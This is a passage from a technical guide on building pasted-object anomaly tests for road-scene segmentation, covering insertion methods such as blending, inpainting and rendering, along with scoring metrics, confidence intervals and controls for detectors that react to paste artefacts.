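| Gaussian blur | 69.8% |
| Poisson blending | 59.2% |
| Border filled in by an inpainting model | 73.7% |

The border treatment alone changed the result by more than 14 points, which suggests that the object detectors had learned partly from the seam. An anomaly detector could do the same. Poisson blending gave the best of these four results for a box of popcorn but by far the worst for a bag of rice, so how much damage it does depends on the object and its surroundings. Anyone who uses it should check each blended object individually.

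Kassel and Werman's own method, in the last row, discards a narrow band of pixels on both sides of the outline and fills the gap with an inpainting model. This removes the green rim around the sheep, works even with an imprecise mask, and leaves the middle of the object untouched. They had to train the inpainting model for the setting, using 600 background images and 400 product images. The method still leaves a trace, though a fainter one, because the filled band is slightly blurred and has a generated texture.

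### Drawing the object with an image generator

De Jorge and colleagues designed POC to avoid cut-outs. It takes a photograph and the name of an object, and combines two ready-made tools. Stable Diffusion generates images from a written prompt, and GSAM, a segmentation model, outlines whatever the user names, even if it is not on a fixed list of classes.

POC first chooses a place for the object. GSAM outlines "the road", and POC picks a region of random size and position within it, subject to limits the user sets. The researchers allowed any position for birds.

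POC then crops a square around the region and gives it to Stable Diffusion with a prompt such as "A good photo of a sheep". The generator tends to fill the region but adjusts the object's size somewhat, drawing a bird much smaller than a rubbish bin in the same space. It also adapts the object to the light of the scene, most noticeably at night, when a cut-out from a sunny photograph would still look sunlit.

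Next, GSAM outlines the new object to produce the mask. It searches only the edited region, because searching the whole image often led it to detect the object in the wrong places. If it finds nothing, POC rejects the image, on the assumption that the generator drew no object or drew it very badly.

The last step repairs the surroundings. Stable Diffusion slightly changes everything in the region it processes, sometimes visibly, as when it redraws lane markings. POC therefore blurs the object's mask to get a soft mask m and combines the two images:

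final image = m × inpainted image + (1 − m) × original image.

This is the compositing formula again, except that the "object" image is an edited copy of the same street, so the soft border mixes road with road. Where m is 0, the original pixels are unchanged. Just outside the object, m is small but above 0, so some of the generated shadow or reflection remains. A long shadow fades out a short way from the object, which may look wrong on a sunny day.

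De Jorge and colleagues also tried two alternatives. First, they ran the finished picture through a second generative model to blend it further, and asked people to compare the results. The second pass made no significant difference in 71% of cases and clearly reduced realism in 25%, and people preferred it in only 4%. Among other damage, it made the lettering on shops and road signs illegible. The second alternative was InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a whole image according to an instruction such as "add a dog on the street". It tended to replace existing things instead of adding new ones. In several images the new object replaced the emblem on the camera car's bonnet.

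The rejection step favours objects that are easy to recognise. GSAM keeps an image only if it recognises the object, so it is more likely to reject strange or half-hidden ones. The remaining objects may also be easier for an anomaly detector to find. Testers can check how serious this is by saving the rejected images and looking through a sample.

De Jorge and colleagues also inpainted familiar things (riders, bicycles, motorcycles, buses, people and cars) to catch detectors that merely recognise generated texture, which amounts to a paste control. They inserted objects from the same list of 25 into street scenes from Cityscapes and from two collections that differ increasingly from it, first Indian roads and then scenes at night or in bad weather. Because all three collections received the same kinds of object, a lower score on one points to the background as the cause.

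### Rendering the object in a simulated street

In StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues inserted 3D models into the streets of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and re-rendered the whole scene with its graphics engine. The inserted object therefore has the same lighting and virtual camera as the street, casts a proper shadow, and has no seam to hide. The engine can also change the weather and time of day for the object and street together.

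StreetHazards uses 250 object models, from cows and refrigerators to submarines and dinosaurs. Its 1,500 test images come from two simulated towns, and its 5,125 training images come from three others. An ordinary wall may therefore get a high anomaly score because the town is new, rather than because the detector is faulty.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that, even with correct lighting, the objects may have the wrong scale and appear in places where they would not naturally occur. Adapting the simulator took them "several months of development and testing". The primary model also has to be trained on simulated streets, because testing a model already trained on real photographs would add a large shift in appearance. The results are therefore more useful for assessing detection methods than for assessing a particular finished detector.

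### Regenerating the whole scene

A more recent approach uses an image generator to produce the street as well as the object. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that cut-outs clash with their surroundings in brightness and colour, and that inpainted objects often have the wrong size or stand in the wrong place. They fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion to follow label maps, which give every pixel a class such as road or building. From a label map and a text describing the scene, the model generates a new photograph-like image, for example a motorway in snow. The layout of the street stays the same while the weather and light change.

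A second component finds the drivable area in the label map and draws 64 candidate boxes there for the anomaly, with larger boxes for nearer positions. Liu and colleagues give the height of a box as H / y, where H is the height of the image and y is the box's vertical position. This makes nearer boxes larger only if y is measured upwards from the bottom of the image, so anyone who rebuilds the method should check the direction of y. A neural network learns to predict suitable boxes from these candidates, an inpainting model draws an object in each predicted box, and a segmentation model outlines the object.

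Liu and colleagues tested whether careful placement helps by removing parts of their method and comparing the resulting images with RoadAnomaly21, the set of 100 web photographs that Chan and colleagues collected. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two sets; a lower value means that the sets are more alike. The full method had an FID of 175. The FID was 190 without the rule that ties size to distance, and 191 without training on the candidate boxes. All three values are high, and 100 photographs are few for this measure, so the ordering is more believable than the size of the differences. Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the images.

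The choice of generator made a difference of similar size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave an FID of 187, version 2 gave 175 and the larger SDXL gave 165. But SDXL needs about 70% more computation than version 2, and the researchers kept version 2 as their standard.

The finished dataset has 10,230 images for training and 1,200 for testing, with 93 kinds of anomaly, six kinds of scene and six weather conditions. Chan and colleagues' 100 photographs contain 26 kinds of anomaly. Liu and colleagues selected the test images by hand from the larger set, so anyone who trains on one part and tests on the other must first remove the shared images.

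Regenerating the street makes the seam around the object less important, since object and background both have a generated texture. But it loses the main advantage of pasting, which is that the background comes from the same source as the training images. For a detector trained on Cityscapes, the road, houses and snow in these scenes are new, as well as the object. If false alarms rise, the tester cannot tell from one image whether the weather or the generator caused them.

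### What each method costs

De Jorge and colleagues compared the earlier datasets with their own on realism, cost and closeness to the training images. They rated the realism of their inpainted objects as only medium, level with StreetHazards and above Fishyscapes Static. They were promoting one of the methods they rated, but the medium mark they gave it makes their ratings easier to believe. The table adds to their comparison the insertion traces that a tester should look for.

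| Method | What the tester needs | Insertion traces to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste with corrections (Fishyscapes) | Objects that somebody has already outlined, and little computation; every new kind of object needs new pictures | Hard or feathered edges, coloured rims, resampling blur, wrong noise, wrong light, no shadow |
| Poisson blending | The same, plus the solution of one equation per colour channel | Shifted colours, faded or partly hidden objects |
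| Inpainted border (DeePaste) | Outlined objects, and an inpainting model trained for the setting | A blurred band of generated texture; light and shadow still wrong |
| Inpainted object (POC) | A prompt, two pretrained models and a graphics processor; no outlined objects | Generated texture, small changes near the object, shadows that fade too soon |
| 3D rendering (StreetHazards) | Months of work on a simulator, a 3D model of each object, and a primary model trained on simulated streets | None at the edge, but less detailed models or textures can stand out |
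| Regenerated scene (ClimaOoD) | Label maps, training of the scene generator and the placement network, and selection by hand | Generated texture everywhere, possibly different in the object because a separate step draws it |

For a detector already trained on photographs, inpainting takes the least effort to produce many kinds of object, while cutting and pasting is the easiest to control. Using both on the same scenes also helps expose a detector that finds sheep only when they have a pasted edge, or only when they have a generated texture, because it will do well on one version and badly on the other.

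### Masks, void pixels and checks by hand

Pasting gives an exact mask only if the edge is hard. After feathering, a pixel on the outline may be a quarter sheep and three quarters road, so labelling it anomalous or normal is arbitrary. Kassel and Werman had the same problem with inpainted borders in a second experiment, which used video from fixed cameras. They could not know whether the inpainting model would fill the border with object or background, so they ignored those pixels in training. A test can likewise mark the feathered edge as void and leave it out of the score.

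The width of the band matters most for small objects. For a square object 100 pixels wide, a band extending two pixels to each side of the outline contains 1,600 pixels, equal to 16% of the object's area. For a square object 20 pixels wide, it contains 320 pixels, equal to 80% of the area, and leaves only 256 of the object's 400 pixels for scoring. Drivers need early warning of small objects, so the band should be as narrow as the feathering allows.

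A mask that is too large makes a detector look worse than it is, especially on FPR95. If 10% of the pixels marked as anomalous are really plain road, a detector that scores the sheep perfectly must flag half of those road pixels to catch 95% of the marked pixels, and it will flag much of the rest of the road as well. If the mask is too small, parts of the sheep are labelled normal, and correct detections there count as false alarms.

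This risk is greatest where a model draws the masks. To estimate roughly how reliable GSAM is, de Jorge and colleagues tested it as an ordinary segmentation model. Its outlines overlapped with the true ones by 75% on average for Pascal's animals, but by only 42% for the classes of Cityscapes. Its task inside POC is much easier, because it is given the object to look for and only a small part of the image to search, so those figures don't measure how good the masks of inpainted objects are. Testers can measure that by outlining a random sample of 50 or 100 inpainted objects by hand and comparing the outlines with GSAM's masks.

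Shadows and reflections need a separate labelling rule. A generated sheep may darken the road beside it, and the darkened pixels still show road but differ from the original photograph. Labelling them normal penalises a detector that reacts to the change, while labelling them anomalous gives it credit for flagging the shadow even if it misses the sheep. Marking them void is again the reasonable choice.

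The scene's original void pixels also have to be left out of the score. Blum and colleagues excluded them because they may be "borderline" cases. For example, a rubbish bin that Cityscapes never assigned to a class is neither clearly anomalous nor clearly familiar. Where the pasted object covers such a bin, the object's label replaces the void label, because the test's builders know what they inserted there.

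Finally, somebody has to look at the images. For Fishyscapes Web, Blum and colleagues checked the downloaded objects by hand, but only for unsuitable pictures, such as those with decorative borders. A keyword search can also return a toy car for "toy" or a person in costume for "bear", and either would put a familiar class among the anomalies. Liu and colleagues chose their 1,200 test images for clear labels, realistic anomalies and a balance of scenes and weather. Choosing for realism improves the images but can remove awkward ones, so the tester should write down the reasons for rejection beforehand, apply them without seeing any detector's output, and report how many images were rejected.

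## Scoring the test and stating its uncertainty

Random scoring gets an AP of 2.5% on Fishyscapes Static but 0.3% on the benchmark's Lost & Found set, where most objects are very small. A real detector's AP will therefore usually differ between the two sets, even if the detector separates objects from street equally well on both.

### How the anomalous share affects precision

One of the detectors that Blum and colleagues built had an AP of 57.2% and an FPR95 of 13.4% on Static. An average Static image has about 45,000 anomalous pixels and 1.8 million normal ones. If a car has to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector flags about 43,000 pixels correctly and 241,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 15%. The AP is much higher because it averages precision over all levels of recall, and the pixels with the highest scores include few false alarms.

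Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR / r).

A detector's precision depends on its recall (TPR), the share of normal pixels it wrongly flags (FPR), and the number of anomalous pixels per normal pixel (r). On Static, r is 0.025. If r falls to 0.003, roughly its value on Lost & Found, and the detector's TPR and FPR stay the same, its precision falls from 15% to 2.1%. The detector's actual FPR at 95% recall (FPR95) on Lost & Found was 24.4%, which gives a precision of 1.2%. Most of the fall in precision therefore comes from the smaller share of anomalous pixels, and the rest from worse detection. The detector's AP fell from 57.2% to 4.7%, but you can't tell from those two numbers alone how much of that fall came from each cause.

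Comparing raw AP across datasets can put two results in the wrong order. Chan and colleagues tested the softmax score on RoadAnomaly21, their web photographs, and on RoadObstacle21, a set of objects on roads. Its AP was 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, but random scoring would give about 14% and 0.3%. Its FPR95 was 72.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and only 16.6% on RoadObstacle21. The softmax score therefore separated objects from background much better on RoadObstacle21, even though its AP was lower there.

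Dividing AP by the random AP does not solve the problem, because even a perfect detector scores only seven times the random AP on RoadAnomaly21, compared with more than 300 times on RoadObstacle21. Averaging AP over several sets is also risky, because the lowest possible AP differs between sets. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) proves that the minimum area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the share of examples in each class. A detector that ranked every anomalous pixel below every normal one would still score about 8% on RoadAnomaly21, but less than 0.2% on RoadObstacle21.

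A tester should therefore report FPR95 and a random detector's AP beside the AP, and convert precision to the value it would have at a common anomalous share. Williams's formula converts any point on the precision-recall curve, and converting every point gives an AP for the new share. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, needs the same adjustment.

Anomalies are often expected to be far rarer in use than in the test. All of Chan and colleagues' images contain an anomaly, and Blum and colleagues removed the Lost & Found images that had none. Suppose only one frame in a thousand on a real road contained an object like those in Static. At the same recall and false-positive rate, fewer than one in 5,000 of the pixels the detector flagged would be anomalous.

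#### Whether AP is the right main score

Blum and colleagues follow the general rule of using AP rather than AUROC for unbalanced data. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes this rule, arguing that AP biases comparisons between models because it depends on the proportion of anomalies. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that AP gives more weight to performance at low false-positive rates, but that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and anomalies are rare.

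The choice of metric depends on how people will use the detector. AP suits an inspector who looks only at the highest-scoring parts. A detector in a car must catch nearly every anomaly, so FPR95 and the precision at 95% recall are more informative. AUROC is also worth reporting because it takes no extra effort and does not change systematically with the anomalous share.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

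Suppose a scene contains one nearby sheep of 9,600 pixels and four distant ones of 100 pixels each. A detector that marks the nearby sheep perfectly and misses the other four has a pixel recall of 96%, although it has found only one sheep in five. All the pixel measures described so far have this bias towards large objects.

Chan and colleagues therefore also score components, which are connected groups of anomalous pixels. For a true component k, let P be all the predicted regions that touch it and A the pixels of all the other true components. Their adjusted overlap is

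sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|,

where the vertical bars count pixels and the backslash means "leaving out". For a predicted region p, with T as the pixels of all true components, the predictive value is

PPV(p) = |p ∩ T| / |p|.

The tester chooses a threshold, such as 0.5. A true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above the threshold and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted region counts as a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is not above the threshold. The summary score is

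F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP).

A detector might mark two sheep of 100 pixels each, and the 10 pixels of road between them, as a single region of 210 pixels. The ordinary overlap for the left sheep is 100/210, or 48%, so the sheep counts as missed at a threshold of 50%. The adjusted overlap leaves out the right sheep's 100 pixels, which gives 100/110, or 91%. The right sheep has the same two scores, and the region's PPV is 200/210, or 95%. With the adjusted overlap, both sheep count as found and there is no false alarm, so F1 is 100%. If the detector had found one sheep, missed the other and flagged a piece of kerb, F1 would be 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

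Chan and colleagues average F1 over 11 thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75, and the result can differ considerably from the pixel scores. On RoadObstacle21, two detectors that compare a photograph with a reconstruction of it had pixel-level APs of 53% and 70%, but both had an average F1 of 40%.

Results should report false alarms alongside overlap. On the same images, one of Blum and colleagues' detectors had an average sIoU of 36%, compared with 20% for the softmax score. But at a threshold of 0.25 it produced 10,972 false regions in 327 images, and its F1 was 4%, compared with 13% for softmax.

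These scores also depend on how the tester turns anomaly scores into regions. By default, Chan and colleagues use the threshold with the best pixel F1, which requires the test labels and again favours large objects. They then delete predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 on RoadObstacle21, limits they based on the smallest true components. A detector in use has no such labels, so a tester should set the threshold and the minimum region size on separate validation images.

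#### Scoring each animal separately

Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object in *OoDIS* that sIoU groups anomalies together. They relabelled Chan and colleagues' images so that every object had its own mask, and the 262 components of RoadAnomaly21 became 739 objects, partly because a flock of sheep can form one component. Chan and colleagues had grouped objects deliberately, because they consider it more important for a car to find every anomalous region than to separate the objects in it. That is reasonable for deciding whether to brake, but predicting where each sheep will go requires separate masks, which a pasted-object test provides with no extra work.

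For this task, a detector outputs a mask and a confidence score for each object it finds. A mask is correct if its ordinary overlap with a true object reaches a threshold. Lowering the required confidence step by step traces a precision-recall curve over objects, and the area under that curve is the instance AP. AP50 uses an overlap threshold of 50%, while the main score averages AP over thresholds from 50% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. Under this rule, the single region covering two sheep counts as one false alarm and two misses.

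Nekrasov and colleagues also report average recall when the detector may keep only its 1, 10 or 100 most confident predictions, and the number of predictions per image, which exposes a detector that produces many masks in the hope of matching something. They break down instance AP by object size for two detectors, UGainS and Mask2Anomaly:

| Object size | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pixels | 8.5% | 1.3% |
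| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.4% | 30.3% |
| Over 10,000 pixels | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| All sizes | 25.2% | 13.7% |

UGainS has nearly twice the overall score, but Mask2Anomaly is better on large objects. Anyone choosing between them would need the scores for each object size as well as the overall score.

Instance AP gives small and large objects equal weight, but the same error at the edge reduces the overlap more for a small object. If a mask is one pixel too wide on every side, its overlap is 96% for a square object 100 pixels wide and only 69% for one 10 pixels wide. The small object then counts as missed at every threshold from 70% upwards. AP50 requires only 50% overlap, so it is worth reporting when the test contains distant objects or uncertain masks.

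### How many objects the test really contains

Neighbouring pixels of one sheep tend to get similar scores, so their scores are not independent. Suppose a test has 20 pasted sheep of 5,000 pixels each, and the detector marks 16 completely and misses four. Pixel recall is 80%. Treating the 100,000 pixels as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about a quarter of a percentage point on either side. Treating the 20 sheep as the sample gives about 18 points on either side, which is a much better estimate of how much recall might vary with another 20 sheep.

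Pasting each sheep into 50 scenes produces 1,000 images, but there are still only 20 sheep. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent images they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of times each cut-out appears, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same cut-out. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 images give about as much information as 39 independent ones. If each sheep is always found or always missed, whatever the scene, ρ is 1 and they give only as much as 20.

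Repeated scenes cause the same problem, because a kerb that triggers a false alarm in one image will probably do so in every image that shows it. Real datasets repeat scenes too. Chan and colleagues count 1,203 images but only 13 scenes in the Lost and Found test set, because many of the images are frames from the same videos.

#### Resampling by object and scene

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the score. For a pasted-object test with one object per image, the draws should be of whole objects and whole scenes:

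1. List the source objects and the background scenes. Count cut-outs from the same photograph as one source, and frames from the same video as one scene.
2. Draw as many objects as the list contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the scenes.
3. Give each image a weight equal to the number of times its object was drawn multiplied by the number of times its scene was drawn.
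4. Recalculate AP, FPR95 and the object-level scores with these weights.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If a sheep is drawn twice and its scene three times, the image combining them counts six times. To compare two detectors, the tester should use the same draws for both and record the difference in their scores for each draw. The detectors' separate intervals may overlap even when one detector is better in nearly every draw.

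The interval applies only to what the tester resampled. Resampling 200 cut-outs of cows and sheep shows how the score might change with other cows and sheep, but not with wheelie bins. Resampling whole classes comes closer to showing how it might change with other kinds of object, but Fishyscapes Static has only 12 classes, too few for a reliable interval. Printing the score for each class is better, because readers can then see whether one or two classes produce most of the result.

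#### Repeating the training

Training the same network from a different random seed gives a somewhat different detector. Blum and colleagues found that the special training some detectors need was often unstable or failed to converge, so a single run may score unusually well or badly. A claim about a method therefore needs several training runs, but a claim about one finished detector does not, because that detector will be used without retraining.

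Retraining a model does not measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images, which requires resampling the images. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 versions of their models, and their confidence intervals cover the variation between those versions, often only a point or two of AUROC. But their test sets for red and green ink contain 22 images each, though the sets for most other colours are much larger. For an AUROC of around 77%, a standard approximation puts the uncertainty from having only 22 anomalous images at about 12 points on either side. Their significance test compares red with green ink across the 25 versions, so it shows that the difference would probably recur if they retrained the models and used the same images, but not that it would recur with other photographs of ink.

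To cover both sources of variation, the tester can pick one of the trained versions at random in each bootstrap draw.

### Choosing settings without using the test anomalies

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as which layer of the primary model to read. If a tester tries every setting on the test anomalies and reports the best score, that score will be too high on average, because the best setting wins partly by happening to suit those images. If 66 settings all had a true AUROC of 70%, and their measured scores had independent random errors of about two points, the best would typically score about 75%. In practice, the errors are correlated across settings, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

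The bias also favours methods with more settings. In their 2026 study of 40 methods, Anthony and colleagues tried 3,795 settings in total and, for each kind of artefact, reported each method's best setting on that same artefact. On one network, the softmax score had one setting, the Mahalanobis score (which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images) had 66, and a nearest-neighbour method had 330.

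Anthony and colleagues had a good reason to test many settings. With the Mahalanobis score, most layers detected red ink better than black or purple, but on some layers the advantage disappeared, so a study of one layer could have reached the opposite conclusion. But their figures show what each method can achieve when the artefact is known in advance. A hospital would have to choose one setting before seeing any artefacts, and they cite earlier work in which the best layer for one artefact was the worst for another.

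The fairest procedure is to choose the settings on objects other than those being scored, fix them, and score the test once. With 12 classes, a tester can choose settings on 11, score the twelfth, and repeat this for each class. Some settings can be chosen without any anomalies. Blum and colleagues point out that for their method, which models the features of normal images, the tester can choose settings by how well the model fits normal images it was not trained on. In factory inspection, people sometimes choose settings using synthetic defects, though the best settings for those may not be the best for real faults.

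The best score on the test anomalies is still worth publishing if the tester labels it as an upper limit. If it is much higher than the score from the fixed settings, the detector's performance depends heavily on the tester knowing the anomaly in advance.

### A minimum reporting list

- The number of images, scenes, source objects and object classes, and the number of anomalous and normal pixels after removing void.
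- AP with the random AP beside it, AUROC and FPR95, with a statement that anomalies are the positive class.
- Precision at 95% recall, both at the test's anomalous share and at the share expected in use.
- Component F1 with average sIoU and PPV, or instance AP and AP50 with the number of predictions per image. Either needs a breakdown by object size, the threshold for turning scores into regions, and any minimum region size.
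- The scores on the paste control, at the same threshold.
- A confidence interval, with a statement of what the tester resampled and how many times they trained the detector.
- The number of settings tried, the objects used to choose among them, and the score with the settings fixed beforehand.
- The primary model's accuracy on ordinary images, before and after any retraining. When Blum and colleagues added void as an extra class, the average overlap between predicted and true regions on Cityscapes fell from 80.3% to 70.4%.

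## Checking that the score does not come from the paste

A detector that reacts to traces of pasting can find every pasted sheep in a test and still miss a sheep in an unedited photo. A tester has to change the editing and the object separately to find out which one the detector reacts to.

### What a detector can find instead of the object

Hard edges are the most obvious clue that an object was pasted. They form a closed outline, so a network that reads a wide area around each pixel can use them to flag the inside of the object as well as its border.

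Enlarging a cut-out leaves a pattern inside it too. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have a brightness of 10, 50 and 30. Doubling the resolution by linear interpolation, a common way to fill the gaps, gives 10, 30, 50, 40 and 30. Every second pixel is now exactly the average of its neighbours, which is rare in unedited photographs. Shrinking a cut-out by averaging blocks of four pixels halves any noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, so a shrunken sheep looks smoother than the road around it. Even a cut-out that isn't resized may differ from the scene in noise, sharpness and compression, because the two photographs may come from different cameras.

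Generated images have their own texture. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) gives a possible example from industrial inspection, where two detectors tended to mark entire generated images of carpet as anomalous. The researchers suggest that the detectors recognised the images as generated, probably because the texture differed from real carpet. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking at example images, and the effect was not measured.

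A detector can come to rely on these traces in two ways. If it learns only what normal images look like, it flags whatever is rare in them, and a hard edge may be as rare as the pasted object. If it trains on pasted examples, pasted borders appear only around anomalies, so it can easily reduce its training error by looking for borders.

*Med-Scout* (2026) describes a precaution against the second problem. The researchers replace a patch of a medical scan with a similar patch from another image and train a model to find it. They add random noise to the patch's border so that the model can't rely on sharp edges. But the ring of noise also marks the insertion, and the model could learn to detect that instead unless some normal images contain similar rings.

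### Pasted animals, real animals and familiar objects

Bevandić and colleagues used six test sets to measure how much their own detector relied on pasting. For the main set, they took 369 large animals from Pascal, resized each to cover at least 10% of a Vistas street scene, and pasted it at a random position. They built a second set without resizing, to rule out any traces that resizing leaves. It has only 31 images, because few Pascal animals covered even 1% of a Vistas scene at their original size. A third set contains eight Vistas photographs of animals that were actually in the scene.

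The remaining three sets are paste controls, with familiar objects and no processing before pasting. In one, the objects come from other Cityscapes images, so the camera setup matches. In another, they come from Vistas and go into Cityscapes scenes, so the cameras differ. In the last, the researchers copied an object to a random position within its own Vistas photograph, which keeps the camera and the weather the same. They scored the pasted pixels as if they were anomalies, so a high AP on a control means that the detector finds pasted content even when the object is familiar.

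They trained the detector on 544,546 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the main object. In some training images, they labelled the contents of the box unfamiliar and ignored the rest of the photograph. In others, they cut out the whole box, resized it to 5% of a Vistas scene and pasted it at a random position, labelling the box unfamiliar and the street familiar. They excluded every Vistas image with an animal on the ground from training, but ImageNet contains many animals, so the training data still included plenty of animals labelled unfamiliar.

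The table compares this detector's AP with the AP of the softmax score from a primary model that was trained on Cityscapes and not on pasted objects.

| Object to be found | Images | Minimum share of the image | Detector trained on pasted boxes | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal animal in a Vistas scene, resized | 369 | 10% | 87.9% | 28.8% |
| Pascal animal in a Vistas scene, original size | 31 | 1% | 78.6% | 9.9% |
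| Real animal in a Vistas photograph | 8 | 0.7% | 25.6% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes object in another Cityscapes scene | 288 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Vistas object in a Cityscapes scene | 1,543 | 0.5% | 34.1% | 7.4% |
| Vistas object copied within its own photograph | 1,873 | 0.5% | 19.7% | 5.7% |

The trained detector scored well above the softmax score on all three controls, so it was reacting partly to the pasting. Bevandić and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say that their results on pasted animals "may be a little too optimistic". They also saw the detector mark the borders of some pasted familiar objects.

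But pasting can't be the whole explanation, because real animals have no pasted border and the detector's AP on them was still about four times that of the softmax score. Resizing also seems to matter little. Without it, the AP was 78.6%, even though the animals were smaller and so harder to find.

#### The effect of the camera

The researchers also tested detectors trained only on whole images, which had therefore never seen a pasted border in training. They labelled every pixel of a street scene familiar and every pixel of an ImageNet photograph unfamiliar. The detector trained on Cityscapes scenes had an AP of 45.5% on Vistas objects pasted into Cityscapes, but only 2.2% on objects pasted from other Cityscapes images.

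Both sets have hard edges, so edges alone can't explain that gap. The more likely cause is the look of the Vistas photographs, including the effect of their cameras, because a detector trained in this way labelled 94% of pixels in ordinary Vistas images as unfamiliar. When the researchers trained on Vistas instead of Cityscapes, the AP on the same pasted Vistas objects was only 9.1%.

That second detector shows why people train on pasted objects despite the risk. It was good at separating street scenes from entirely unfamiliar images, such as indoor photographs, with an AP of 89.2%. On the resized animals its AP was 13.1%, well below that of the softmax score. Bevandić and colleagues attribute this to the fact that none of its training images had a border between familiar and unfamiliar content. Adding such borders by pasting taught the later detector to locate objects within a scene, and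 apparently also to react to the pasting.

#### What these results leave open

The 59-point gap between the 78.6% on unresized animals and the 19.7% on moved objects does not isolate the response to novelty, because AP depends on the share of pixels that belong to the objects, and the researchers report only minimum sizes.

The AP scores only loosely limit the share of pixels that the animals or objects could cover, because the lowest possible AP rises with that share. The lowest AP for any detector on the unresized animals was 2.4%, which would be impossible if the animals covered more than about 5% of the pixels. The same calculation gives a limit of about 6% for the moved objects. The two shares could therefore be similar or differ by a factor of ten. If a detector had a precision of 80% with animals covering 5% of the pixels, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision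 of only 28% with objects covering 0.5%. With a tenfold difference like this, the smaller share alone could account for much of the gap.

The comparison with real animals is weak for a different reason. It uses only eight images, so finding or missing one large animal can change the AP considerably. The researchers show three of them. The detector outlined the animal accurately in one and reacted to the animals in the other two. The whole-image detector trained on Vistas is not a fair baseline here, because its training data still included Vistas photographs with animals whose pixels were labelled familiar.

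The moved objects also test more than pasting. A detector that flags a car copied into the sky may be reacting to the car's position, and Bevandić and colleagues designed this set to show whether a detector notices objects in unusual locations. On the Cityscapes controls, by contrast, the AP of 7.6% may understate how strongly their detector reacts to pasted edges. The detector was trained on Vistas scenes and sometimes mistook parts of ordinary Cityscapes images for anomalies, and such false alarms lower the AP.

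The test animals come from Pascal, but none of the controls uses Pascal objects. Pascal also contains cars, buses, bicycles and people. Pasting those into Vistas would have been the closest control for this test, because they are familiar objects from the same cameras as the animals and would have been outlined and resized in the same way.

### When Fishyscapes changed its blending

Blum and colleagues came across the same problem when they improved the way they inserted objects into Fishyscapes Web between March and June 2019. The methods that lost most were those that estimate how probable the primary model's internal features are. For each location in the image, such a method takes the features z from a layer of the primary model and compares them with a probability density p that it has learned from Cityscapes training images. The version with the best AP in March combines several layers:

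score = minimum over layers l of [−log p_l(z_l) − c_l].

The first term is large when the features are improbable. The constant c_l is the average of that term over the layer's training features, and subtracting it puts the layers on a similar scale. Because the formula takes the minimum, a pixel scores high only if its features are improbable at every layer.

| Method | AP, March | AP, June | FPR95, March | FPR95, June |
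|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, minimum over layers | 78.9% | 41.9% | 9.3% | 47.1% |
| Feature density, weighted average of layers | 73.2% | 40.4% | 6.0% | 26.5% |
| Feature density, one layer | 61.2% | 30.4% | 10.8% | 34.6% |
| Similarity to the nearest training features | 50.4% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 33.1% |
| Softmax score | 17.7% | 17.8% | 33.6% | 38.1% |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1% | 54.7% | 15.9% | 15.3% |
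| Void as an extra class | 52.9% | 56.8% | 13.3% | 14.7% |

Bayesian DeepLab repeats its prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the predictions disagree. Its AP and that of the void class rose slightly, while the AP of the softmax score did not change. Every method that compares features with the training set lost AP. By June, the best of them trailed two methods that it had beaten by more than 25 points in March.

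The share of anomalous pixels can't have caused the drop in AP, because random scoring had almost the same AP in both months (2.6% and 2.8%). The June objects were probably not harder in general either, since the other methods would then have lost AP too. The new processing is therefore the most likely cause. Methods that compare features with the training set are sensitive to anything unusual about the pixels, whereas the softmax score changes only if the class probabilities change.

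The cause is uncertain, though, because the objects and the processing changed together. The new objects may have been harder for these methods in particular. Several processing steps also changed at once, including the blur, which hides the seam but also removes fine texture that a detector could fairly use to recognise a strange object. A fall in AP after blurring may therefore mean that the detector lost a false clue or a real one. Running each month's objects through the other month's processing, March and June, would have separated the effect of the objects from that of the processing, but it would not have shown which kind of clue the detector lost.

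#### Familiar objects in later versions

From January 2020, Fishyscapes Web also included pasted familiar objects. Blum and colleagues took cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bikes from the Cityscapes training images and discarded any that were partly hidden. For each test image, they decided at random whether to insert one of these or an anomalous object.

The 2021 journal version of the paper reports that this addition had no effect on the feature-based methods. It concludes that these methods had been detecting traces of the blending in March 2019 and that the June changes appear to have fixed the problem.

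This is good evidence, but the control is not strict. Blum and colleagues placed the anomalies at random and matched their colours to the scene, but did neither for the familiar objects. A detector that reacts to the colour matching or to odd positions would therefore flag the anomalies and ignore the familiar objects, as if it had detected novelty. The familiar objects also came from the images that the feature-based methods had used to learn what is normal. Such a method is likely to score those cars as more normal than cars from other photographs, which makes the control too easy to pass.

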